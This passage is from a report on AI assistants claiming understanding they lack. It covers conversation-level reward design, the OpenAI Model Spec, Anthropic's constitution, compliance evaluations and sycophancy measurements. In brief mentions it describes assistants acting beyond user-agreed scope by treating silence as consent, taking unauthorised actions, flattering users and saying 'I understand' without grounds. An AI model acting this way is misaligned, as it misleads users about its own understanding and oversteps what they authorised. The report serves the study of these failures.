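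reward for a reply = average, over simulated continuations, of the score for the whole conversation given the user's goal

This applies the earlier argument for scoring whole conversations instead of single replies. The benefit of asking appears only over many conversations with different goals, because in any one of them a lucky guess still beats a question.

The method depends on realistic simulated users. If they always answer questions clearly and never lose patience, the model will learn to ask too many questions. If they explain every misunderstanding immediately, guessing will seem less harmful than it is, because real users sometimes give up or fail to notice a mistake.

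Scoring the whole conversation also does little to discourage an empty "Got it". Suppose two assistants ask the same questions and produce the same work, but one adds "Got it" to every reply. Their simulated conversations will score the same unless the phrase changes what the simulated user does or the scoring penalises it. Real users might check less after reading it, so a simulation would have to reproduce that effect for training to correct for it.

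Other work focuses on when an assistant should ask questions. Lin and colleagues describe AskBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether asking improves the outcome. They also describe a 2025 method that chooses questions based on how uncertain an agent is about a tool's settings. In a flight search, such an agent might ask for the date if it is unsure, but not for the departure city if the user has already given it. In *Navigating Rifts*, Shaikh and colleagues suggest using their forecaster as a reward model. The forecaster would need to improve first, because its weak predictions would become part of the training signal.

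### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that set out how their models should behave. These rules affect training and evaluation, but they don't guarantee that the models will follow them. OpenAI (2026) describes its Model Spec as partly a target for future behaviour.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives rules different levels of authority, with "guideline" as the lowest. In the February 2025 version, as listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, "Don't be sycophantic" was a user-level rule, one step above a guideline. Stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions "when appropriate" and expressing uncertainty were guidelines, so user or developer instructions could override them more easily.

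The October 2025 version distinguishes between misreading a user's goals and making mistakes on a task the assistant has understood. To avoid misreading goals, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions as appropriate. For mistakes in carrying out the task, it recommends avoiding errors and expressing uncertainty. This resembles the earlier distinction between confidence in the interpretation and confidence in the answer.

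OpenAI's release notes list several other relevant changes. In September 2025, the company added a principle that agents may act only within a scope the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly. Implicit agreement is the difficult part, since agents have mistaken silence for consent. In October 2025, it added examples of acknowledging the feelings of people with ungrounded beliefs without reinforcing the beliefs. A revision in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which models may otherwise go along with. It also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which should be relevant to promises an assistant can't keep.

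Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and procedures. It requires Claude to be truthful, calibrated and non-deceptive, and states that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them about themselves as well as about the world (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). An unfounded "I understand" would seem to violate this, because it is a claim about the assistant itself.

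Amanda Askell of Anthropic discussed flattery with Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Askell said it is acceptable to say something "that's hard to hear", though not harshly, and described this as a way of showing care for the person. This view, like the work on receptive disagreement, separates kindness from agreement.

#### What the companies measure

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 requirements. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median grade over five attempts was at least 6.

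| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |

GPT-5 Thinking scored highest in a test that it also graded, so its lead over the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking may not be real. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading criteria against human labels, but they warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test averaged fewer than three conversations per requirement, too few to give a reliable rate for any single requirement, such as asking for clarification. The conversations were also short and simple, so they show little about whether a model acts on corrections over many turns.

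Anthropic has a broader evaluation called Constitutional Adherence. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes on the constitution, it covers seven groups of principles, including helpfulness and honesty. Under these principles, helpfulness should come from care for people, not from a drive to please them.

The company has also measured sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to results quoted by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. An assistant could meet all four criteria and still say "I understand" after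 misreading the question.

### Words, behaviour or both

| Remedy | Effect on words | Effect on behaviour | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning a phrase | May remove it or produce a substitute | Unknown | Anecdotes |
| Asking for more questions | Many more questions | Questions no more selective | One experiment with an old model |
| Forecaster | Adds questions to selected requests | Asks first more often | One benchmark that favours the method |
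| Rollback | Not measured | Fewer traces of the old reading | About 40 trials per condition |
| Two-phase reply | Adds a question | Fewer wrong commitments | About ten trials per policy |
| Grounding Layer | Adds a question when the gate blocks an action | Far fewer unauthorised actions | Ten combinations of model and memory, with simulated tools |
| Training on whole conversations | Can change both | Can change both | Depends on realistic simulated users |

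A remedy that changes only behaviour can make "Got it" true more often without making it more informative. Return to the listener who says "Got it" after 90% of the requests they understand and 85% of those they misunderstand. Suppose that better handling of ambiguity raises the share of requests they understand from 70% to 90%, but they use the phrase as freely as before. Hearing it then raises the probability of understanding from 0.90 to:

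(0.90 × 0.90) / (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.85) ≈ 0.905

The user is much better off because of the better handling, not because the assistant says "I understand." To make the phrase informative, an assistant would have to leave it out when it had probably misread the request. It would therefore need to recognise its own misreadings, but in the puzzle experiment GPT-4.1's confidence was only modestly better than chance at separating right interpretations from wrong ones.
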